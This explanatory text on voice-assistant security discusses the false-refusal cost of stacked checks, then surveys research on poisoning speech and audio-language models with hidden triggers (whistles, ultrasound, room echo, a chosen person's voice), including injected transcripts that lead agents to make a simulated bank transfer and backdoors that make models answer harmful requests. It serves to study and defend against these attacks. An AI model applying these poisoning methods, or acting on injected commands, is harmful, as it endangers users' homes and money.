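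Adding checks makes an assistant refuse more genuine requests. If every request must pass three checks, each with a 1% rate of wrong refusals, and the errors are independent, the assistant rejects 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of genuine requests. At 50 requests a day, that is about three wrong refusals every two days. A maker can apply the checks only to requests that could do serious harm, instead of lowering the thresholds. If two of the 50 daily requests involve a lock or a payment, a single check with a 1% error rate refuses a genuine user about once in 50 days, which most people would probably accept for a front door.

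An average also hides who gets refused. Suppose five people each make ten of the 50 requests. If the check makes no mistakes with four of them but rejects the fifth 5% of the time, the household's average is still 1%. A maker that looks only at the average would not notice that every refusal falls on the same person.

A real user who is wrongly rejected is likely to be someone whose speech was rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues note that detectors trained on English may do worse in other languages, and that adding artificially accented English to the training data can reduce the problem. A child's voice changes with age, and illness can alter an adult's voice within days, so a voice profile may stop matching the person who recorded it. Someone who speaks through a synthetic voice could fail both the clone detector and the liveness check every time.

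These people may also depend on the assistant most. A user who can't easily reach a light switch or turn a key loses more from a refusal than one who can. If the only remedy is to turn off the check for the whole home, everyone there loses its protection.

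## How does poisoned training data plant a hidden rule in a speech model?

Voice checks and liveness detection can protect an assistant only if its speech models learned what their maker intended. An attacker who alters the training data can plant a hidden rule in a model before anyone uses the speaker. The model might then interpret any word as "off" when somebody whistles, or accept a stranger as the owner in one particular room. Researchers have planted both kinds of rule, mostly in small models that recognize only a few dozen words.

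### What a model learns from labelled clips

A typical command recognizer in these experiments takes a one-second clip and picks a word from a fixed list, such as "yes", "stop" or "off". Each training example pairs a clip, x, with a label, y, that names the word in the clip. For each clip, the model gives every word on the list a probability. A training program measures how badly these probabilities fit the labels, adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the fit, and repeats this many thousands of times.

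The usual measure of misfit for one clip is

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the label)

A clip adds 0.01 to the total if the model gave its label a probability of 99%, and 6.9 if the model gave it 0.1%. The training program adjusts the model to make the total over all clips as small as possible, which is its only standard of what is correct. If a background hum helps to predict the label, the model will learn to use the hum as readily as a vowel.

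### Adding a trigger and changing the label

In the standard backdoor attack, the attacker takes some of the clips, mixes a trigger into each and replaces the label with a word of their own choice. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, give a convenient notation, slightly simplified here. If N is the number of clips and γ is the poisoning rate, the training set has two parts:

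- a clean part, with (1 − γ)·N unchanged pairs (x, y)
- a poisoned part, with γ·N pairs (G(x), t), where G adds the trigger and t is the attacker's target word

The maker does not know about the division and trains on everything together, so the program minimizes

sum of loss(x, y) over the clean part + sum of loss(G(x), t) over the poisoned part

Suppose a maker has 10,000 clips, 1,000 for each of ten commands, one of which is "unlock". The attacker picks 100 clips in total from the other nine commands, adds a short whistle to each and changes the label to "unlock". The poisoning rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. For simplicity, suppose also that the model always assigns 99% probability to its top-ranked word and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine.

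| What the model has learned | Loss on 9,900 clean clips | Loss on 100 altered clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten words, ignoring the whistle | 99 | 680 | 780 |
| The ten words, and that a whistle means "unlock" | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| To answer "unlock" every time | 60,500 | 1 | 60,500 |

In the first row, the altered clips are 1% of the total but cause 87% of the loss, so the program keeps adjusting the model to fit them. These clips come from different people saying different words, but all contain the whistle. No clean clip does, so the model can learn a rule about whistles without increasing its loss on the clean clips. The last row shows why the model doesn't abandon its normal task, which would increase the loss on the clean clips far more than it would reduce the loss on the altered ones.

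The model could also reduce its loss by memorizing the 100 altered clips individually, and the whistle would then have no effect on a new recording. Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate on clips containing the whistle that were not used in training. They measure accuracy on ordinary clips separately.

### Keeping the labels correct

A reviewer can notice this attack because the labels are wrong, for example when a clip of someone saying "stop" is labeled "unlock". But if 1% of the clips are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 60% chance of finding none of the altered ones.

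An attacker can avoid the problem by altering only clips that already have the desired label. But when a clip labelled "unlock" contains the word "unlock", the model can learn to predict the label from the word, with little need to use an added whistle. Cai and colleagues say attacks with correct labels usually work less well because the genuine features of the word interfere with the trigger.

Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, got round this with adversarial audio. SLU stands for spoken language understanding, which here means turning a spoken command directly into an action, an object and a place, such as "activate", "lights" and "kitchen". The hidden rule was to turn "activate" into "deactivate" whenever a car horn sounded. The attack had three steps:

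1. Take training clips that really say "deactivate".
2. Alter each one slightly, until a stand-in model mistakes it for "activate".
3. Add the car horn and leave the label alone.

The victim's model is trained on a clip that resembles "activate" to the model but is labeled "deactivate", and the easiest way for it to fit that label is to learn to associate the car horn in the clip with "deactivate". A person who checks the clip hears "deactivate" and a car horn, so the label is correct to a human listener.

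The attack success rate depended on how many of the eligible clips the researchers altered:

| Kind of attack | 1% altered | 2% altered | 5% altered | 10% altered | 20% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | 81.7% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Correct labels, random clips | 1.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% | 97.0% | 94.3% |
| Correct labels, easily confused clips | – | – | 79.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

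The result in the last row came from a better choice of clips. The stand-in model already mistook about 1% of the "deactivate" training commands for "activate", so the researchers started with the clips that were hardest for it to classify, which needed the least alteration. The paper's summary attributes the 99.8% to poisoning 10% of the training data, but the percentages in the experiments count only clips with the one action that the attacker altered, so the poisoned share of the whole data set was smaller.

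With 1.5% of eligible clips altered, the best run reached a 99.3% success rate. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues repeated that attack ten times, changing only the random numbers used in training, the success rate averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points. An attacker cannot ask a maker to retrain the model, so the average is a better guide than the best run.

The attacker in these tests also knew the design of the victim's model and how its maker trained it, which the changed-label attack does not require. But the horn can be quieter in an attack than it was in training. In a model trained with the horn 20 decibels below the speech, the horn still triggered the hidden rule 99.4% of the time at 30 decibels below, or about a thirtieth of the speech's amplitude. At 40 decibels below, the rate fell to 67%.

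### Changing the result for a single recording

A poisoning attack does not need a trigger if the attacker knows in advance exactly which recording the model will hear. In *VENOMAVE*, presented in 2023, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues aimed to make a speech recognizer write the wrong word for one chosen recording by altering only the training data, not the recording itself.

The attack targeted a hybrid recognizer because commercial products such as Alexa used that design. In a hybrid recognizer, a neural network assigns each short frame of sound to a piece of a word, and a hidden Markov model joins the pieces. To make the recognizer transcribe a recording of "eight" as "nine", the attack has to make the network assign every frame to a piece of "nine" instead of a piece of "eight".

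For each frame, the researchers selected frames from other recordings that really belonged to the right piece of "nine". They then altered those frames to make this quantity small:

|Φ(target frame) − average of Φ(altered frames)|² / |Φ(target frame)|²

Φ is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. The final step separates classes with flat boundaries, so if it puts a group of points in one class, it must also put every point between them in that class. Once the altered frames surround the target frame, the network can hardly learn to classify them as "nine" without also classifying the target as "nine".

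Φ changes when the victim trains a new model on the poisoned data, so Aghakhani and colleagues retrained a set of stand-in models from scratch in every round and adjusted the altered frames to suit them all. The attack succeeded in 43.3% of trials with one stand-in model and 86.7% with eight.

That result comes from 30 recordings of single spoken digits. The success rate stayed between 80% and 86.7% when the victim used a different network, or when the attacker had recordings of only half or none of the victim's speakers. On a larger set of 35 words, the attack worked for 11 of 15 recordings, or 73.3%.

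The paper reports that 0.17% of the digit data and 0.14% of the word data was poisoned, measured by duration. For the digits, the altered stretches added up to about 25 seconds in more than four hours of audio. They were spread over some 390 of the 8,623 training recordings, so the poisoning rate is about 4.5% when measured by number of recordings, as in most other papers. That rate is more relevant to an attacker who can contribute only a few files.

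In a listening test, 23 English speakers wrote down the original digits for 87.1% of the altered recordings, so a reviewer comparing each recording with its label would find few contradictions.

To test the attack in a room, the researchers played the target recordings through a small loudspeaker to an iPhone. The recognizer transcribed 73.3% of the digit recordings as the attacker's digit, but only 33.3% of the recordings in the larger set as the attacker's word. In simulated rooms, the rates ranged from 20% to 73.3% and mostly fell as the echo grew longer.

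Aghakhani and colleagues also used the same poisoned data to train a different type of recognizer, which turns sound into words with a single network. Four of the 11 attacks that had succeeded on the original recognizer also worked on this one. The paper reports this as 36.4%, but it is just over a quarter of all 15 original attempts.

The attack targets a specific recording, which limits what it could do in a home. The poisoned models made no more mistakes on other recordings of the original and target digits than on the remaining digits, so if a resident said "eight", the model would most likely recognize it correctly. The attacker has to get the chosen recording played in the house, perhaps in a video or an advertisement. The recording would sound harmless, and a search for hidden adversarial audio would find nothing because the file is unaltered.

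### Ultrasound, pitch and birdsong

A backdoor with a trigger works on many recordings, but only if the trigger reaches the microphone. In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas, Conti and colleagues used a pulse just above the range of human hearing as the trigger. In their strongest tests, altering less than 1% of the training clips gave a 100% success rate. Longer pulses worked better, and since people can't hear the pulse, an attacker can make it last as long as the speech. The researchers also put a poisoned model into a phone app and changed its answers by playing the pulse from a laptop and from home cinema speakers.

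Ultrasonic triggers are hard to plant because of how speech systems store sound. A recording can only contain frequencies below half its sampling rate, the number of measurements taken each second. Speech systems commonly take 16,000, so the model can't learn from anything above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues converted their clips to 44,100 measurements a second, a rate that some public speech services accept, though the researchers acknowledge it is not typical. Xin, Lyu and Ma tried an ultrasonic trigger at the usual rate in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2023). It succeeded 14.6% of the time on one network and 2.5% on another, while guessing among the ten words would succeed 10% of the time.

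An attacker can get past this limit by using the same microphone flaw that makes inaudible commands possible. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes an attack whose training clips contain the audible by-product that a microphone creates when it receives a particular ultrasonic signal. The model learns to react to this by-product, so the attacker can later trigger it by playing the ultrasound. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) instead uses triggers that ordinary phones and laptops can play, at less than half the power of the background noise. In tests on wake words and speaker recognition, these triggers had success rates of more than 98.2% when supplied as audio files and 81.0% when played through the air.

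An attacker who changes the speech itself doesn't need ultrasound. In *PBSM* (2022), Cai, Zhang and colleagues raised the pitch of whole clips and placed a very short, loud signal beside the loudest part of the speech, where the louder sound masks it. With less than 1% of the clips poisoned, the attack's average success rate across three small networks was close to 90%. The higher pitch was especially useful against a network that processes sound in order and remembers what came before. Brief pulses had little effect on such networks at low poisoning rates, but a higher pitch lasts the whole clip.

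In the listening test, 20 volunteers each heard 20 altered clips. All but one found the clips natural and intelligible, and none noticed the added signal. However, they did not compare the clips with the originals, and a householder would know what a family member normally sounds like. Accuracy on ordinary clips changed by 0.64 percentage points on average, which suggests that people with naturally high voices rarely trigger the rule. A chosen person's voice can also serve as a trigger.

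Xin and colleagues used everyday sounds as triggers. With 5% of the clips poisoned, rain, a whistle and a bird call each activated the backdoor between 96.1% and nearly 100% of the time. Rain still worked more than 90% of the time when only 2% of the clips were poisoned, and also when the trigger lasted only a tenth of a second. When the researchers left the labels correct, they had to poison 5% of the clips to exceed 90% success on one network and more than that on the other. They also recorded people speaking while cicadas sang outdoors and found that the real cicadas could activate the backdoor.

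An attacker who uses the sound of rain as the trigger never has to visit the house but cannot choose when the attack happens. The model would output the same wrong word for every command given while it rained, and the household would soon complain. A whistle is easier to time. Xin and colleagues suggest that rarer sounds, such as thunder, are harder to discover, though they also give the attacker fewer chances.

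### When the room is the trigger

Most added sounds lose some of their effect between the loudspeaker and the microphone because echoes distort them. *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the echoes as the trigger instead. The attacker needs no device and speaks in an ordinary voice, and the room's echoes cause the assistant to misunderstand the words.

A microphone receives a voice directly and then again, more faintly, from the walls, ceiling and furniture. If x is the voice, h is the room's pattern of echoes and n is noise, the recording is

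recording = h ∗ x + n

The sign ∗ means that each moment of the voice produces a copy of the pattern, scaled by the voice's value at that moment, and the copies add up. If the pattern is (1, 0, 0.5), meaning a direct sound and then an echo half as strong two steps later, a voice of (2, 1) arrives as (2, 1, 1, 0.5). The pattern differs between rooms and between positions within a room.

Measuring the pattern directly requires equipment that would attract attention. The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker knows only the room's dimensions, the materials of its surfaces and the positions of the speaker and the assistant. From the first two, a standard formula estimates how long sound takes to die away by 60 decibels:

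time in seconds = 0.161·V / (−S·ln(1 − α))

V is the volume of the room in cubic metres, S is the total area of its surfaces in square metres, and α is the average share of sound they absorb. One of the test rooms measured 6.80 by 5.85 by 2.70 m, so V is 107 and S is 148. If the surfaces absorb 20% of the sound, the reverberation time is about half a second. A neural network trained on data from real rooms then generates many plausible echo patterns for the test room.

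The attacker adds these echo patterns to training clips and changes the clips' labels. The echoes attract little notice because developers routinely add them to clean recordings to prepare a model for real rooms. To keep ordinary users from setting off the backdoor, the attacker poisons only clips of one extra word or one outside speaker. The backdoor then activates only when that word or voice occurs together with the room's echo.

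Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three command recognizers and three speaker recognition models in five rooms. With 10% of the clips poisoned, average success rates were above 92% for commands and above 97% for speaker recognition when a loudspeaker played the test speech. Good results required poisoning at least 5% to 6%. In a comparison under the same conditions, other triggers survived the air less well or were easier to hear:

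| Trigger | When played in the rooms | Altered clips that listeners identified |
|---|---|---|
| Single tone | Success fell markedly | 77% |
| Ultrasound | Success fell markedly | 50% |
| Background noise | Worked, but two of six models lost accuracy on normal speech | 87% |
| Short calculated sound | 35% to 98% success | 74% |
| The room's own echo | 92% to 100% success | 22% |

The short calculated sound is based on an attack by Shi and colleagues (2022), who optimized the trigger and the model together so that the trigger would survive distortion and work at any point in the speech. Chen and colleagues object that this attack requires full knowledge of the model and control over its training. The 30 listeners in Chen and colleagues' test had first heard examples of altered clips, so they were more alert than most people.

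Five volunteers who were not in the training data then spoke to the models. The attack's average success rate ranged from 43% to 95% for commands, depending on the model, and from 86% to 100% for speaker recognition. A successful attack on speaker recognition made the model identify a stranger as a known speaker because the stranger was standing in the right place. Comparing voices cannot stop this because the attacker has corrupted the comparison.

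Liveness detection does not help either, because the attacks come from a person speaking and there is no loudspeaker to detect. The researchers rebuilt Void, which looks for signs of a loudspeaker, and it had an equal error rate of 42% at telling their attacks from ordinary speech, compared with 50% for guessing.

The trigger depends on the room staying roughly as it was. In a test room, adding or removing chairs made little difference, but rearranging the desks and chairs greatly reduced the attack's success rate. People walking about reduced it slightly. A backdoor made for one room worked between 37% and 69% of the time for commands in a room of similar size and materials, and usually much less often in a dissimilar one.

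The attacker also needs an unusual combination of access to the training data and knowledge of the target room. Chen and colleagues consider three possible attackers: a publisher of training data, an employee of the assistant's maker, and the maker itself. Any of them could plant a rule in assistants used in millions of homes, but this trigger would work in only one home and perhaps a few that resemble it. A former partner knows the living room well enough but probably can't influence the training data. The method makes most sense against a single valuable target, such as an office, or in places built to the same plan, which might include identical hotel rooms with the same furniture.

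### From ten words to a whole assistant

Most of these models are tiny. The three networks that Koffas and colleagues attacked have between 180,000 and 6 million adjustable numbers, and the main recognizer in the *VENOMAVE* word tests has about 265,000. They learned from short clips of single spoken words. But the tests cover several quite different types of network, and backdoors worked in all of them, so the weakness comes from fitting a model to labels that nobody has fully checked, rather than from any one design.

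The results apply most directly to wake word detection, which is a similarly small task. A backdoor in a wake word detector could make a smart speaker start recording when it picks up a sound chosen by the attacker, or fail to start when its owner says the wake word. Unlocking a door would still require a further command.

Planting a complete command in a speech recognizer is harder than making a model with ten possible answers write "off" instead of "stop", which requires changing only one decision. The recognizer would have to write every word of "unlock the front door", or at least enough of them for the language model to identify the command. Even with digits, Aghakhani and colleagues found that success fell from 86.7% for one word to 75% for two and 60% for three or four.

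The command model that Li Xinyuan and colleagues attacked is closer to a home assistant because it outputs an action. It is more like the older Alexa, with its fixed categories of request, than Alexa+.

Poisoning rates from small data sets also do not transfer easily to large ones. In the natural sound experiments, 5% came to about 1,000 clips, or 17 minutes of audio, which one person could prepare in an afternoon. For a maker with 100,000 hours of speech, 5% would be 5,000 hours. The attack would remain practical only if success depended on the number of altered clips rather than their share. There is a small hint that it might in the work of Koffas and colleagues, who altered up to 80 clips in each of two data sets and found no significant difference in the results. Those 80 clips were 0.59% of the smaller training set and 0.21% of the larger. Because these shares differ by less than a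 factor of three, they are a weak basis for predicting what happens at the scale of a commercial assistant.

The share of data that must be poisoned also varies with the task. *MasterKey* (2023) describes a backdoor in speaker recognition that succeeded every time with 15% of the data poisoned but only about half the time with 3%. Several of the command-word attacks succeeded almost every time at 3%. For speech recognition, tests on models that transcribe whole sentences are more informative. *Hidden in Plain Sound* tested one such model, OpenAI's general speech recognizer Whisper, using environmental sounds as triggers.

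## What does poisoning do to an assistant built on a language model?

A poisoned command recognizer can only swap one word on its list for another. In an assistant built on a language model, a poisoned speech recognizer could add a whole instruction in plain English to the transcript, and the language model would determine how to carry it out. If the language model had only the transcript, it could not detect that nobody had spoken those words.

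Attackers also have more places to hide a backdoor, since developers often assemble these assistants from parts that other organizations trained.

### Which part holds the backdoor

An audio language model typically has three parts. An encoder turns sound into lists of numbers, a connector converts those lists into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, built a small model of this kind and poisoned its parts in different combinations. Their trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, about as loud as the speech. In one attack, the clicks were meant to make the model replace the transcript with "This is a malicious sentence". In the other, a click was meant to make it describe any speaker as angry. The researchers altered 5% of the training clips for the transcription attack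 and 7.5% for the emotion attack. A single click was enough to change the reported emotion, but the transcription attack needed a click roughly every second because each one affected only the speech around it.

| Parts that learned from poisoned data | Transcription attack | Emotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
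| Language model only | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, before the other parts were trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector, before the other parts were trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model, before the other parts were trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder was the best place for a backdoor, but keeping it clean did not protect the model. When the researchers poisoned only the other two parts, both attacks still succeeded 91.0% of the time. The clean encoder evidently passed on enough information about the clicks for the other parts to learn the rule.

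The last three rows show what happens if a developer downloads one poisoned part and trains the rest on clean data. The transcription attack disappeared completely. The emotion attack survived only when the encoder was the poisoned part, since the other two figures are close to the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the correct transcripts in the clean data directly contradict the attacker's sentence, so training removes the rule. Emotion is harder to judge, so "angry" remains a plausible label for many clips.

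A home assistant depends far more on the transcript than on the speaker's emotion, so this is mostly good news. But a backdoor that only has to spoil the transcript is harder to remove. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, planted one in HuBERT, an open speech encoder, by minimizing

κ·distance(encoder's numbers for speech with the trigger, v) + loss on ordinary speech

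Here v is a fixed list of numbers, and κ sets how strongly the training favours the backdoor. When the trigger sounds, the encoder produces nearly the same numbers regardless of what anyone says, so the parts after it receive little information about the words spoken.

The researchers then fine-tuned the poisoned encoder, training it further on ten hours of clean speech to build a speech recognizer. It got 11.4% of words wrong, the same as a recognizer built from a clean encoder. When the recording included a siren, the poisoned version got 98.4% of words wrong and the clean one 14.4%. When the researchers played the speech and the siren from two loudspeakers, each a metre from a microphone, the error rates were 82.7% for the poisoned version and 24.8% for the clean one.

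The siren also raised the equal error rate of a speaker recognition system built on the poisoned encoder from 5.5% to 31.3%. This attack could stop an assistant from understanding its owner and make its voice check unreliable, but it could not insert a command to unlock the door. Training the whole recognizer for much longer, on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech, brought the word error rate with the siren below 20%.

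### Words as triggers

Transcription normally removes sounds such as clicks and sirens but keeps words, so a backdoor in the language model of a cascaded assistant can use a word or phrase as its trigger.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tested word triggers on the software that plans a household robot's actions. They left the main language model unchanged and poisoned only a small set of added numbers that adapts it to the robot's tasks. The planner still worked well without a trigger, but a trigger made it produce a plan to injure the user or damage the kitchen. At least one trigger worked every time. They also demonstrated the attack on a real robot in a laboratory.

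The triggers included made-up words, supplied as text. A speech recognizer might replace such a word with a familiar one, which would disable the trigger. It would transcribe an ordinary word more reliably, but people would also say that word by chance.

An attacker may plant such a rule much earlier, in the web text from which a language model first learns. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three small language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Poisoned documents that described the hidden rule in ordinary prose made up 0.1% of this text. The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The trigger was a company's name in a file's location.

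The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests with the trigger. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so for 13.1%. None of the poisoned models issued the command in a standard test without the trigger.

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single request. The poison also totaled about 100 million tokens, a lot for one attacker to publish. The attack still worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. These agents read only text, but the language model in a home assistant learns in much the same way. Checking the assistant's speech components would not find a backdoor in its language model.

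### Speed, emotion and other qualities of speech

An audio language model also receives qualities of speech that a transcript leaves out. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tested five such qualities as triggers in three open models. They used a collection of spoken harmful requests that the models should refuse. In 5% of the training clips, they changed the speed, emotion, accent or volume of the speech, or added background noise, and replaced the refusal with an answer. The hidden rule was to answer a harmful request if the trigger was present and refuse it otherwise.

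| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background noise | 82% | 98% | 86% |
| Accent | 34% | 41% | 78% |
| Volume | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Emotion still worked as a trigger more than 90% of the time when the researchers poisoned only 3% of the clips. Volume almost never worked, probably because the models are not very sensitive to loudness.

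The accent trigger made little difference on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. Its average success rate was 53%, but the same models failed to refuse about 45% of those requests even without the trigger.

Lin and colleagues also tried two defences. The first, a program that keeps only the parts of a recording that contain speech, cut the success of the noise trigger from 89% to 1%. The speed trigger still worked 83% of the time on average, because it was in the speech itself. The second defence blended the poisoned model's internal numbers with those of a clean model. It removed some backdoors, but Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on clips without a trigger fell to between 0.1% and 22%.

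An attacker would gain little from getting a home speaker to answer a forbidden question. It would be more serious if poisoning taught the assistant to link fast or angry speech to an action, because a resident could then trigger that action without the attacker doing anything more. Lin and colleagues did not test actions, and they altered the clips with software, which may not have the same effect as naturally fast speech.

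### One person's voice as the trigger

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made a backdoor that activates when a specific person speaks in their natural voice, whatever they say. The attacker has to control the fine-tuning of the speech model, but afterwards needs no access to the device or the home.

Because speech recognition normally evens out the differences between voices, the attack begins by making them more prominent inside the model. In the first training phase, the researchers used recordings of 251 audiobook readers and minimized

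transcription loss + 0.3·speaker loss

The speaker loss measures how badly a temporary add-on identifies the reader from the encoder's output. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the encoder to represent each voice more distinctly. The researchers then discarded the add-on, which left the recognizer with its original structure.

In the second phase, they trained the model on clips of the target labeled with the attacker's text. They mixed in correctly transcribed clips of other people so that the model would learn to react to the target's voice and not to speech in general.

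The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The training data included two minutes of Dench's real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. All the tests used real speech from other recording sessions. With only the two minutes of real speech, the attack succeeded 72.6% of the time on Whisper-medium, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's recognizer. Adding the cloned speech raised this to 90.2%. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two made almost no further difference.

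In the simplest test, the model was supposed to write "I am hacked" instead of what the target had said. The researchers repeated it with four other actors:

| Model | Success with Judi Dench | Success with four other voices |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 49.9% to 67.7% |
| Whisper-large | 99.5% | 70.7% to 96.0% |
| Parakeet, a recognizer from NVIDIA | 97.0% | 38.1% to 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio language model | 77.4% | 8.3% to 50.9% |
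| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a larger version | 92.4% | 3.8% to 43.1% |

The headline figures for Dench are not typical, and five voices from one public collection are too few to show what makes a voice a good trigger. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points for Dench on Whisper-medium. But this attacker controls the training, so they could train several poisoned models, test them and release the best.

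The backdoor still worked under moderate interference. Added noise reduced its success rate on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and simulated echo reduced it to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it more, to 53.2%.

Other people rarely set off the backdoor in the two recognizers. It activated on 1.7% of their clips with Whisper-medium and on none with Parakeet in the main test. The Qwen models were much less selective. On one standard speech collection, they wrote the attacker's phrase for 26% and 19% of clips, none of which came from the target. Whisper-medium did not do this, but its word error rate on the same collection rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, a rise that a careful maker might notice.

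For some targets, similar voices also triggered the attack. When the target was the actor Naomi Watts, 10.9% of clips from the 16 people who sounded most like her triggered it in Whisper-medium. Relatives in one household may sound alike, and a product with millions of users would have many whose voices are close to the target's. Strange transcripts in other homes could therefore expose the attack.

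Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing "not". This worked in 35.0% of the clips where such a change was possible, and in 12.6% without the first training phase. A transcript altered this way looks much more natural than "I am hacked". But the method needs an existing negative or an auxiliary verb such as "is" or "can", so it would not change a short command like "unlock the front door".

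### From one voice to a bank transfer

The most relevant test for an assistant that can act used a simulated bank account. It went as follows:

1. Dench says something unrelated to money in a recording.
2. The poisoned recognizer transcribes the words and adds a request to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium did this for 93.2% of 190 test clips.
3. A language model with tools for operating the account receives the transcript as the user's message.
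4. The language model decides whether to make the transfer.

For the last two steps, the researchers took up to 32 transcripts containing the request from each of three training runs. They gave them to GPT-4o and three Claude models, none of which they had poisoned. The share of all clips that would lead to a transfer is roughly the product of the two success rates. For Whisper-medium and Claude Haiku, it is

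0.932 × 0.479 = 0.446, or about 45%

| Agent | Transfers when Whisper-medium added the request | Estimated share of all clips | Transfers when Qwen2.5-Omni 3B added the request | Estimated share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |

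Qwen2.5-Omni 3B added the request to fewer clips (77.4%), which lowers its overall estimates. The paper's summary gives 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for carrying it out, but neither figure matches the detailed results. GPT-4o's rate with Whisper-medium varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points.

Even the lowest of these rates would be dangerous in daily use. If each request independently had a 38% chance of causing a transfer, five requests would cause at least one about 91% of the time.

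*Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the agents obeyed because the request seemed to come straight from the user. This makes the attack harder to stop than a malicious calendar invitation. Developers can at least label the text of an invitation as coming from outside, but here the attacker's words are part of the user's message.

A spoken confirmation might not stop the transfer either. If the assistant asked whether to send $5,000 and the owner said "no", the same poisoned recognizer would transcribe the reply and could add the request again. The question would at least warn the owner that something was wrong.

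The experiment used a simulated bank, with no smart speaker or real account. An added request to unlock a door would take the same route through the system, but a home assistant may apply checks that the bank lacked.

### Disguising the voice and retraining the model

One possible defence is to disguise the speaker's voice before the recording reaches the speech model. A home assistant would have to check the voice profile first, since the disguise would make the owner unrecognizable. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods on the backdoors for Watts and another of the actors, Dev Patel. One shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. On Whisper-medium, it reduced the attack's success rate to 3.4% for Watts and 7.3% for Patel. The other transcribes the speech and regenerates it in a different voice, which stopped the attack almost completely.

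Neither method reliably stopped an adaptive attacker who included disguised clips of the target in the poisoned training data. The attack then succeeded 52.6% to 99.1% of the time across Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. The reported rates cover only the target's voice, not other people's disguised voices, so the models may have learned to recognize the disguise itself. Such a backdoor would activate for everyone in the home and would be easier to notice.

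Retraining on clean speech worked much better on Whisper-medium:

| Training after the attack | Whisper-medium, Patel | Whisper-medium, Watts | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Clean speech from an unrelated collection | 2.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| Clean speech from the same collection, without the target | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
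| Clean speech from the same collection, with the target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A maker who fine-tunes Whisper-medium for its own product would probably remove this backdoor without knowing it was there. The attacker therefore has to control the last stage of training or supply a model that the maker uses unchanged. For Qwen2.5-Omni, only training that included the target's own voice removed the backdoor completely for both people, and a maker would not normally know whose voice to include.

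## Could bad data get into a real assistant?

Researchers can poison their own models easily because they prepare the training data themselves. An outside attacker would first have to get altered recordings or text into the data that a company such as Amazon, Google or Apple uses. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which covers voice assistants and the company's other AI services, lists possible sources that include licensed data, Amazon's own data, open-source collections and material from the web. Some services also run on models that other companies built. The disclosure does not link any source to a particular part of Alexa+, so it shows possible routes for an attack but not how much the assistant depends on each source.

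### Volunteers and paid suppliers

An attacker may need only an account to contribute to a volunteer speech collection. Xin and colleagues considered this route when they used rain and birdsong as triggers. They assumed the attacker could upload some of the clips but knew nothing about the model. They did not try this on a real collection.

If a second volunteer compares each clip with its text, they would notice wrong labels but would probably accept a correctly read "unlock" with rain in the background. But attacks with correct labels usually need more clips, and hundreds of rainy recordings from one account might look odd.

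A paid supplier can alter recordings of many people at once. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) point out that many organizations rely on outside companies for speech data because they can't collect it themselves. By altering 1,062 of 124,459 training recordings (0.85%), the researchers made a speaker recognition model identify anyone as one chosen person whenever a short click sounded, such as that of a pen or computer mouse. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary speech was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for a model trained on unaltered recordings, so a buyer who tested only accuracy on ordinary speech would not notice the attack.

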